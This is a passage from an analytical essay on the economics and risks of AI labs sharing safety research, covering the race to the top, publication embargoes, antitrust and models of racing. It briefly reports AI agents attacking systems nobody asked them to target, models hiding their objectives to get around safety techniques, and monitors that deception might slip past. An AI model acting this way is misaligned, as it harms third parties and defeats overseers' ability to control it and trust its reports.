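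Even if nothing leaks, the arrangement creates a conflict of interest. In Arrow's account, a seller of information has to reveal it before the buyer will pay. A scientist who asks an AI model for help is in a worse position, because they reveal the idea and also pay. That mattered less when the company selling the model did no biology. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants to make research and development in the life sciences ten times as fast. R&D World doesn't consider Anthropic a drug developer yet, but thinks it wants to look like one to the drug companies it sells to. Those companies have unpublished results to protect, much as they did when AlphaFold 3 was available only through DeepMind's website.

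Mestre said he would stop using Claude altogether, despite Anthropic's denial. If a model has open weights, scientists who share his worry can keep their unpublished work on their own computers. For example, a university that runs Evo 2 and its autoencoder on its own machines doesn't have to send any sequences to Arc or Goodfire.

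## Why would a lab give safety research to its competitors?

AI labs give away much of their safety research, although Arrow's account suggests a company has little commercial reason to fund findings its competitors will get for free. Some of the labs' reasons are still commercial. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has explained his reasons at length, and in 2025 he urged his competitors to do more safety research themselves.

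### Amodei's appeal to his competitors

Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* argued that AI was improving faster than anyone's ability to understand it. Amodei hoped interpretability would become a kind of MRI scan for AI models, able to reveal a tendency to deceive people or seek power. He expected this within five to ten years, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

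He therefore encouraged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to invest more in interpretability, and gave them a commercial reason to do so. Anthropic would try to use it "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries where customers need explanations. Mortgage lenders, for example, must legally be able to explain their decisions, which can prevent them from using a model that nobody understands. He wrote that competitors who didn't want Anthropic to gain this advantage should invest in interpretability too.

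A company that only wanted the advantage would have kept quiet. The appeal makes more sense as part of what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a safer practice, wins customers or staff with it, and so pushes its competitors to do the same. Once they all have, nobody has an advantage, but every company's models are safer. This works only if the practice has commercial value and competitors can copy it.

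Publishing helps competitors copy the research, but it also shrinks the advantage that is supposed to worry them. Anthropic avoids this problem partly because its methods are easier to share than its ability to use them. It can therefore publish a lot of interpretability research and still be the first to sell a product based on it.

The commercial plan could undermine the safety plan. In a footnote, Amodei compares interpretability to a hidden test and advises companies to be very hesitant about training their production models on its results, because the test would no longer be independent. Explaining a loan decision to a customer doesn't raise this problem, but a competitor that adopted interpretability to make better products might well use it in training, as Goodfire has done to reduce hallucinations.

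### What the lab gets in return

A serious accident at one lab could lead to restrictions on all of them, so a lab may benefit from making its competitors safer. Suppose a lab would lose $20 billion if a competitor's AI caused a disaster and governments restricted the whole industry. The chance of this is 5% a year, and publishing a new monitoring method would reduce it to 4%:

expected gain = (0.05 − 0.04) × $20 billion = $200 million a year

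On these invented figures, the lab would benefit financially from publishing if doing so cost it less than $200 million a year in sales. But if the disaster would also cost everyone else $300 billion, publishing is worth another $3 billion a year to them. A lab that considered only its own losses would withhold some research that society would want it to publish.

A real accident in 2026 led to this kind of reasoning. In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, as it became known, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every leading AI company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but less severe ones. The following month, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), Anthropic warned in the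 prospectus for its planned share sale that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

That warning gives Anthropic a strong reason to prevent its own accidents but a weaker one to prevent a competitor's, because customers might switch to Anthropic after a minor accident elsewhere. The motive is most convincing for disasters large enough to affect the whole industry. It doesn't explain why a lab would help others fix everyday faults.

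Recruitment is a more immediate benefit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks these recruits to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked these claims, but the company's conduct is consistent with a recruiting motive. For example, Amodei's 2025 essay mentions open jobs on the interpretability team.

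A good reputation can also raise expectations that a company later fails to meet. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, largely because he believed that its founders understood the risks of AI and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He rose to lead a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he explains that he left that year partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

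A lab can also benefit if its methods become the standard, since its staff know them best. Amodei's 2025 essay proposed a law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models. This would let companies learn from each other, but it would also make a company that had invested heavily in interpretability look good. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, suspects that Anthropic supports the rules it prefers, because it opposed a strict California safety bill in 2024 and later endorsed a much weaker one. However, Anthropic eventually said that the benefits of an amended version of the 2024 bill probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of the later law.

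Zarkesh sees mixed motives at OpenAI too. In 2026 OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which are among the figures leading labs guard most closely, with no assurance that its competitors would publish theirs. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" because it could help the labs agree on a common way to pace development. He adds that OpenAI may expect a pacing rule based on perplexity to suit its competitive position.

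Finally, safety can help sell a product. Customers will pay for reliable answers and perhaps for explanations, but they dislike restrictions. Amodei says that competitors sometimes use Anthropic's strict safeguards against biological weapons as a sales argument against the company. According to Zarkesh, competitive pressure also led Anthropic to reverse its decision to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement in which a company keeps no record of a customer's requests. Even when safety attracts customers, a lab can advertise a safer product without telling competitors how to make one. The sales motive therefore better explains why a lab would do safety research than why it would give that research away.

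### What labs keep back

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. DeepMind imposed a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, and researchers had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. DeepMind said its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish. But a former scientist there told the newspaper that being unable to publish was a "career killer", so DeepMind may have lost some of the recruiting benefit that Amodei describes.

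The embargo seems to have depended on a paper's commercial importance, not on whether it concerned safety. But two of the papers that DeepMind reportedly blocked did concern safety. One found that DeepMind's Gemini model was less capable or less safe than competing models, GPT-4 in particular. The other described vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, and the company reportedly feared that publishing it would look hostile. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers about security flaws and said it published them after giving the developer time to fix the flaws.

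DeepMind kept publishing interpretability research under these rules. Its team announced disappointing results with sparse autoencoders a few days before the Financial Times article and released Gemma Scope 2 in December. The sparse autoencoder results made a research method look bad, while the blocked comparison would have done the same to a product. If DeepMind chose what to publish on that basis, the rules would do little to slow interpretability research but could hide the findings that customers and regulators most need. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because they don't know how many papers were withheld.

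Legal risk gives labs another reason to withhold embarrassing results. A paper showing that a company knew about a dangerous fault could help someone who later sued over it. This motive is hard to test because companies seldom announce that they have held back a paper on legal advice. Companies that sell shares also have a reason to disclose such results, because they have to warn investors about serious risks. In its prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

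Anthropic also limits the use of Claude Fable 5 for developing frontier AI, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026). Anthropic said it feared helping other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards. Publishing interpretability research while refusing this kind of help is reasonable for a lab that wants differential progress, but a company protecting its lead would do the same, so the policy alone is weak evidence of motive.

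### Have competitors followed?

If a competitor adopts a practice soon after Anthropic, both may be reacting to the same event or to pressure from the same government. The case for a race to the top would be stronger if the competitor had not already been working on the practice and had to give up money or time to adopt it. Internal documents naming Anthropic's example as the reason would be better still. The public evidence mostly consists of dates:

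| Practice | Anthropic | Competitors | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written policy on testing and safeguarding more dangerous models | September 2023 | OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 | Governments were asking for such policies |
| More interpretability research | Amodei's appeal in April 2025 | Every frontier lab had a team by September 2026 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had large projects in 2024 |
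| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Commitment on 12 September 2026 | OpenAI promised the same within days | OpenAI had just had a serious accident of its own |

The evidence is weakest for the 2025 appeal. Google DeepMind had deprioritized its basic research on sparse autoencoders a month earlier, and nothing public shows that Amodei's essay changed DeepMind's plans or OpenAI's. Comparing the number of interpretability researchers at each lab before and after April 2025 would be much more informative than knowing that a lab has an interpretability team.

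Evaluators are a better case because OpenAI publicly acknowledged the connection to Amodei's proposal. He proposed that independent evaluators would have desks, access badges and company laptops to monitor safety practices from inside. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "great idea" and said his company would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A promise is easy to make, so the test is whether OpenAI's evaluators get as much access as Anthropic's and can report what they find.

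Competitors can also copy a leader that weakens its safety commitments. In 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped a commitment to pause capabilities work unilaterally under certain conditions. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax some requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If Anthropic's example is as influential as Amodei believes, weakening a commitment should influence the industry too.

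### Calvin, Zarkesh and the cost of leading

That revision was on a list of nine complaints that Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, made against Anthropic in October 2026. He was responding to the company's defence of a draft AI bill that had leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the list. Four of the complaints were about expansion:

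- Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips.
- It had made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power.
- Claude now led 26% of its AI development tasks.
- It was using enormous amounts of computing power to speed up its own AI research.

Two were about safety policy. Anthropic had dropped the commitment to pause and had written a weaker framework with no binding rules for models used inside the company. The other three were about its public conduct. It had told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked people were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration", a statement it later walked back. It had said that "you can't do safety from second place". It had also drafted a bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

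Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer but disadvantaged Anthropic. The most striking was to delay the company's Mythos models. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had them in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead. He also listed Anthropic's work on California's safety law, its biological safeguards, its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and its long public reports on its models. Of Calvin's points, he called the four about expansion ordinary business, defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the other three better.

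The reply is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, although Mowshowitz thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic will share safety research, because only the public reports, among the nine decisions, give competitors much that they could use in their own safety work. Delaying Mythos, for example, protected the public from Anthropic's product without making other companies' products safer.

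Calvin and Amodei disagree mainly about whether Anthropic needs to be ahead. Amodei says the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is behind, but far better for one that is ahead, and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. His argument could justify almost any expansion, since more chips and faster research would always help Anthropic stay in front. To be testable, it would need some limit, such as the most acceleration that a given improvement in competitors' safety would justify.

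In his letter, Zarkesh explains why Anthropic might have trouble setting that limit. If its staff believe they are more likely than their competitors to do good, they will see staying ahead as a moral duty and falling behind as dangerous for everyone. The belief also gives them a reason to keep thinking badly of competitors, because a kinder view would make their own acceleration harder to defend. Zarkesh found it "deeply unsettling" to consider that his own work might have made the world worse. He still credits Anthropic with valuable alignment research and real sacrifices, including moving many capabilities researchers to safety work.

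EconoTimes quotes him adding that it is difficult to lead people by example after alienating them. This seems truer of policies than of research. OpenAI could build on Anthropic's 2023 autoencoder design without trusting Anthropic, because its own researchers could test the method. But a lab that agrees to a common safety standard usually has to trust the others to follow it when nobody is checking.

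Other critics think the company's reputation for safety is misleading. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, joined a statement accusing Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), came shortly before the planned share sale, when investors as well as customers and recruits might value a reputation for safety.

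### Cooperation and antitrust law

Even hostile competitors have sometimes worked together directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more false statements. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model was at least as well aligned as Claude in most of its tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests.

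Each company had its models tested for free by outside experts who had designed different tests, and each let a competitor publish the faults it found. The embarrassment was limited because both had released newer models by the time the results came out. The companies remained rivals. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of use, but said it would still allow access for safety testing.

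The labs also have a permanent organisation for sharing safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the members announced an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Private exchange suits findings that would be dangerous to publish, but outsiders can't see how much the members share, and companies outside the forum don't benefit directly.

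Closer cooperation became public on 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's essay. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He compared this to the way airlines have long helped each other prevent accidents. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) also reports that he thought the three companies did not need an antitrust exemption to coordinate on safety. Altman agreed that they did not need to wait for one.

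Amodei was more cautious, writing that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support. He and OpenAI were probably thinking of different activities. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Joint research on how models deceive users would seldom do that. An agreement to delay products or limit how fast models improve looks much more like companies restricting supply, even if they do it for safety. Companies that meet to discuss test results could also end up discussing prices or release dates.

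Uncertainty about antitrust law could discourage even harmless exchanges. US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which left company lawyers with less official advice. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take data. A 2015 law gave companies similar protection for sharing information about cyber threats. The senators' proposal covers sharing information, so it probably wouldn't protect an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

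A lab can publish a method without making an agreement with anyone, so antitrust law gives it little reason to hesitate. The law matters more for findings too dangerous to publish, such as a way around a model's safeguards against biological weapons, because labs can share them only in private.

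## When does sharing safety research lower the total risk?

Publishing a safety method lowers the total risk if other labs adopt it, it works on their models, and it removes more danger than it adds. A method adds danger when it also makes AI more capable, because dangerous systems then arrive sooner and everyone, including labs that never adopt the method, has less time to prepare.

Labs don't automatically adopt the safety research that others share. OpenAI built on Anthropic's autoencoder design within eight months, but a research tool is easier for a lab to accept than a safeguard that makes its product slower or more restrictive. Some methods also need reworking before they can be used on another model. For example, a probe trained on one model's activations is of little use on another without retraining, because the two models arrange their activations differently.

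The simplest argument for sharing is that nobody knows who will build the first really dangerous system. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), collaboration on safety would make it more likely that whoever first deploys superintelligence knows how to align it. Such collaboration might succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail.

### The case for differential progress

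Bostrom, and later Sandbrink and colleagues, argued that people who cannot stop a dangerous technology may still be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. This strategy suits AI labs quite well, because stopping capabilities research would require nearly all of them to agree, while one lab can speed up safety research on its own and, by publishing, elsewhere too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which AI that predicts attacks could help society manage AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build. If the attack-predicting AI comes first, defences will be better at any given level of danger.

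Safety knowledge also accumulates. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) treats it as a stock, so what researchers learn now protects every later model. A method shared two years before the most dangerous systems arrive should therefore do more good than the same method shared two months before.

The argument is much weaker when the same finding improves both safety and capabilities. Bostrom's vaccines and biological weapons are different products, so a government can fund one and ban the other. But a probe that detects cheating in a coding model can also provide the training signal for a better coding model. Chan and colleagues discuss a similar case, AI that finds software vulnerabilities, where the effect on risk depends heavily on whether defenders can use it before harmful uses spread. The effect of sharing a safety method depends heavily on what each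 lab does with it first, and customers will usually pay more for a better coding model than for a monitor.

A paper can also speed up safety more than capabilities and still raise the risk. The outcome depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, and Gan points out that nobody has measured that.

### An invented example

Some arithmetic shows how the conditions interact. A hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12:

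1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 11.3%

The rest of the example is invented. Leave out the lab that found the method, which can use it either way, and suppose the other labs together have a cumulative hazard of 0.12. Sharing the method cuts this by 10%, and each month of lost preparation raises it by 3%. If sharing costs one month:

0.12 × 0.90 × 1.03 ≈ 0.111

1 − e^(−0.111) ≈ 10.5%

If it costs four months, the probability is about 11.4%, slightly worse than if the lab had kept the method to itself. The break-even point is the number of months t at which the two effects cancel:

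0.90 × 1.03^t = 1, so t = ln(1/0.90) / ln(1.03) ≈ 3.6 months

If the labs that adopt the method account for only half the hazard, the cut in total hazard falls to 5%, but all the labs still lose the preparation time. The break-even point therefore falls to about 1.7 months.

| Months of preparation lost | Chance of catastrophe if all adopt | Chance if labs with half the hazard adopt |
|---|---|---|
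| 0 | 10.2% | 10.8% |
| 1 | 10.5% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 11.7% |
| 4 | 11.4% | 12.0% |

The starting hazard cancels out of the break-even formula, so two people who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is could still agree on whether to publish, if they agree on the 10% and 3% figures.

The 3% may be too low. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a month of ordinary safety research cuts all later hazard by about 8%. Losing a month would therefore raise it by about 9%, before allowing for the shorter time spent exposed to danger. The break-even point would then be 1.2 months with full adoption and 0.6 months with half. Gan chose the 8% to fit other people's judgements about AI risk, rather than measuring it.

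The 10% is probably far too high for a single paper. If a paper cut the hazard by a tenth of 1%, the break-even point would be about one day, even with the original 3%. Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days, but even a speedup that small could outweigh the safety gain from such a paper.

### Why racing labs cut corners

The example assumes that labs behave the same way whether or not they receive the method. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models labs that choose how careful to be as they race to build the first very powerful AI. Each lab has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The lab with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

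A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

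s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

with s equal to 1 if this comes out higher. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more competitors or more enmity, and more when skill matters more than cutting corners (a high μ). The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
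|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information about how capable the teams are raises the risk in every row, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to take risks.

The model doesn't include safety research, but publishing such research could change several of the model's inputs. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries as one way to build trust and reduce enmity. In the model, if two teams know each other's capabilities, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 67% to 42%.

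Publishing could also help the runner-up catch up. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 80%. If a published finding halves that lead, the safety level falls to 40%. Safety research that also advances capabilities is therefore especially dangerous in this model if it helps the runner-up more than the leader.

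The result about information is less certain. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe a later model in which revealing capabilities usually reduces the risk, except in a fiercely competitive race where cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

### What labs do with a safety gain

People sometimes take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. Robert Trager and four colleagues built a model of how this might happen with AI. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces the model with an imagined breakthrough that makes many AI systems much easier to align. Every company learns the method, yet a few years later their systems are as risky as before, because the companies have used the extra safety to deploy more powerful systems and stay ahead of their rivals.

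Labs can keep using better safety to go faster until they reach a performance boundary, where further improvement is prohibitively expensive. At that boundary, better safety lowers the risk because labs cannot use it to go faster. Shared safety research may therefore help most when labs care little about safety, because such labs are already going as fast as they can. If labs are fairly careful, a small safety improvement may only encourage them to speed up, and only the largest improvements are guaranteed to lower the risk.

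Modeling Cooperation adds that the risk could end up higher than before, but considers this highly unlikely in practice. The model leaves out capabilities externalities, in which safety work helps researchers advance capabilities.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models competitors for whom coming second can be so bad that they race however large the shared catastrophe might be. Since danger doesn't slow these competitors down, they shouldn't compensate for safer AI by racing faster.

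How easily labs could cancel out a safety gain depends on how much harder safety becomes as AI improves. Jensen and colleagues use this formula:

safety = A × X^α × p^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds that a lab avoids causing a disaster. The parameter A describes how productively the lab uses computing power for safety, and θ describes how quickly safety gets harder as its system's performance rises. Suppose a shared method doubles A, and the lab keeps using the same amount of computing power for safety. Its risk would return to the old level if performance rose by a factor of 2^(1/θ). That is a fourfold rise if θ is 0.5, a doubling if θ is 1, and a 41% rise if θ is 2. Nobody knows which case is closest to reality, because there is much less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does.

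Gan's paper on racing labs gives a more moderate estimate of compensation. In its model, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake. Each lab takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed adds but gets the full advantage of arriving early. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe from racing at full speed at 75%, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

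If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept racing at the same speed, the risk would fall to 63%. But the labs would respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on capabilities from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

Most of the benefit remains partly because extra computing power speeds up development little in this model. Doubling a lab's research share from 25% to 50% shortens development from 22.1 months to 18. But Gan also assumes that each lab always devotes 5% of its computing power to safety. A real lab that received its competitors' safety research might do less of its own, and the model leaves out that form of compensation.

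### Sharing with a rival that is behind

How a lagging competitor responds may depend on how close it is to the leader. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a country that is behind often leaves a risky technology unused unless it catches up. Jensen and colleagues found that when better performance makes safety much harder, subsidies that bring competitors closer together lead them to take less care over safety. A published finding that makes training cheaper could act like such a subsidy.

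A leader could instead ask for something in return for its research. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) analyses a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the leader has a reason to offer this pact if the two are not too close in capability. Once a lab has published a method, it can no longer offer that method in such a deal.

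In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a follower country that starts six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Gan estimates that if the leader stopped, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, because it would have less left to learn from the leader as the gap closed. Halving the rate at which knowledge spreads would extend this to 14.9 months. If the leader used the extra time for a longer pause, the chance of a global catastrophe would fall from 29% to 18%.

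Sharing safety knowledge, by contrast, can lower the risk. Gan assumes that the follower normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If both countries paused capabilities research for 36 months and the follower matched the leader's safety research, the risk would fall from 2.3% to 1.6%. In Gan's example, each country would also gain more from cooperating and be less tempted to cheat, so the pause would remain worth maintaining for 25.5 months instead of 18.9.

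These results support sharing safety knowledge while protecting knowledge about capabilities. But in this model, safety research doesn't affect how fast capabilities advance, so Gan's calculation is of little use for judging a method that both improves safety and speeds up capabilities.

### Automated research and the replication lag

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, said the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors.

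Automated researchers could greatly shorten the time rivals spend reading a paper and writing code to replicate it, but they would save less time on large training runs or on checking that the copy works. Rivals took about four months to produce a rough equivalent of AlphaFold 3 but about two years to match it on antibodies, and automation would probably shorten the first period more than the second. Automation could also reduce the in-house expertise a lab needs to use published research. A lab without an interpretability team might have AI agents apply a published method, so safety research could reach more labs, along with any side effects on capabilities.

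A finding may improve capabilities sooner than it improves safety. Chan and colleagues think safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour. An AI agent can check immediately whether it has raised a programming score, but it may not find out which deceptions a monitor it built would miss. A rival could therefore use a paper to improve its product within days but need months to build a trustworthy safeguard from it. There is little evidence on this yet, so Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track whether automation helps their safety teams as much as their other teams.

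A lag of a few months also matters more when progress is faster. In Gan's scenario, labs racing at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They make half of that progress in the last three months, when three quarters of the danger occurs. If a safety method took four months to reach a rival during that period, it would arrive after the race was over.

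Faster research also makes it more likely that a rival would soon have found the method anyway. Publishing it would then make less difference to both safety and capabilities.

### Would slowing capabilities help?

*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow development of the most advanced AI. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, but that today's models teach them a great deal and an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

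The effect of sharing a safety method would depend on what a rule limits. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) sets out four options.

| Option | Example | Likely use of a better safety method |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | Making existing models safer |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Lowering risk, with little room to speed up |
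| Older models for AI research | Only models trained at least nine months earlier | Mostly lowering risk, since the age limit stays in place |
| Maximum risk | About 1% per company per month | Going faster until the risk reaches the limit again |

If labs only had to stay below a maximum risk, they could use all of a safety gain to go faster, so the rule would allow risk compensation by design. The AI Futures Project sees an advantage in this, because labs could move quickly when it was safe and then use more capable AI for safety research. Sharing a safety method would lower risk more under minimum shares.

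Regulators would find it hard to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, and most projects will probably involve both. The requirement to publish addresses this by making labs share everything they do with their safety allocation. A lab that used the allocation for capabilities research would have to fund all of that work itself and give the results to its competitors. However, labs might keep their best code and algorithms out of published experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant to their real systems. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a 5% minimum and letting auditors approve exceptions.

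Gan's paper on racing labs extends the same logic to capability findings. In its model, if every lab immediately published all such findings, none could get ahead, and they would slow down as much as if they had agreed on the best common speed. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it also reaches foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

During a slowdown, capabilities gains from safety research make up a larger share of total progress. The AI Futures Project's projections allow labs to spend 5% of their computing power on capabilities and assume that side effects of safety work are worth another 5%, so half of the effective effort on capabilities would come from safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the shares of compute before knowing how safety research works, unless that research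 also advances capabilities.

Slowing capabilities would make shared safety work more dependable, but not necessarily more valuable. In Gan's race, the 25% improvement in safety research lowers the risk by 9 percentage points. A mild limit that held the labs at their original speed would raise that benefit to 12 points. A very strict limit would leave little risk to remove. At the common speed that would be best for the labs jointly, development takes 69 months and the risk is already only 5.8%, so the same improvement lowers it by less than one point.

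No such limit exists yet. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and regular meetings on standards. These commitments could help good methods spread, but the accord doesn't cover how fast the companies may develop AI.

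## Which safety research should be published, and to whom?

Without a rule on how fast labs may go, each lab decides for itself what to do with a finding that could improve both safety and capabilities. For most safety results, the decision is easy. Bostrom writes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much about other things. People disagree about findings that do reveal such things, as some interpretability research might, and about whether labs can share them with some people but not others.

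### The case for openness

Researchers miss mistakes in their own work, and the usual remedy is to have other people check it. Bostrom suggested that safety research may need this checking more than capabilities research does. A developer who overrates a model's abilities soon finds out because the model fails at its tasks, but one who overrates its safety may get no warning before an accident. Publication helped expose a mistake of this kind in work on sparse autoencoders. Labs spent years improving reconstruction before tests on artificial data showed that it was a poor measure of quality, and those tests were possible because the labs had published their designs.

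Publishing also lets more people contribute, since most people who could do alignment research don't work at a frontier lab. Bostrom thought outsiders might spend a larger share of their effort on safety, because safer AI benefits everyone while a better product mainly benefits its owner. He added that the argument could reverse for an unusually altruistic group, which might attract less conscientious contributors by opening up. In an April 2023 debate on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, an academic from the University of Melbourne said that his colleagues would publish something either way, and that he preferred it to be interpretability research.

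The third premise is that outsiders should be able to check safety claims. If a lab justifies releasing a model by claiming that its monitor catches nearly all deception, outsiders need to know how the lab tested the monitor.

Finally, openness makes it harder for one company to monopolise powerful AI. Bostrom accepted this but noted that if everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, so influence would depend more on existing wealth. The monopoly argument also supports sharing capabilities research more than safety research, because publishing a better architecture might do a lot to help a weaker company catch up, while publishing a better monitor does little.

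### The case for restraint

Publishing an idea is irreversible, because even if the authors delete the paper, someone may have saved it or may remember the method well enough to rebuild it. The post that opened the 2023 debate therefore recommended caution by default.

The next premise is that a finding useful for either safety or capabilities will mostly serve capabilities, because far more people work on capabilities and improving them is probably easier. One participant in a related discussion observed that this doesn't quite follow. Capabilities may be easier to improve because there are many ways to do it, in which case one more way adds little, while a first workable approach to a hard safety problem could be worth much more.

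Several participants also expected interpretability to become more useful for capabilities as it became more useful for safety. One wanted to understand language models well enough to write a model by hand that was about as good as GPT-2. He thought that interpretability had hardly helped capabilities because it didn't yet work well, and that such deep understanding could bring massive improvements.

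A good record so far may therefore be misleading, especially if a few findings account for most of the spillover. In that case, a few harmless papers would be weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

Bostrom worried more that openness would make the AI race closer than that it would speed up AI in general. As in the model of racing labs, a developer with a smaller lead has less time for precautions, such as a safeguard that takes six months to build after the rest of the system is finished. This is a reason not to share algorithms and code, but it applies to a safety paper only if the paper gives competitors something similarly useful.

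### Soares's proposal

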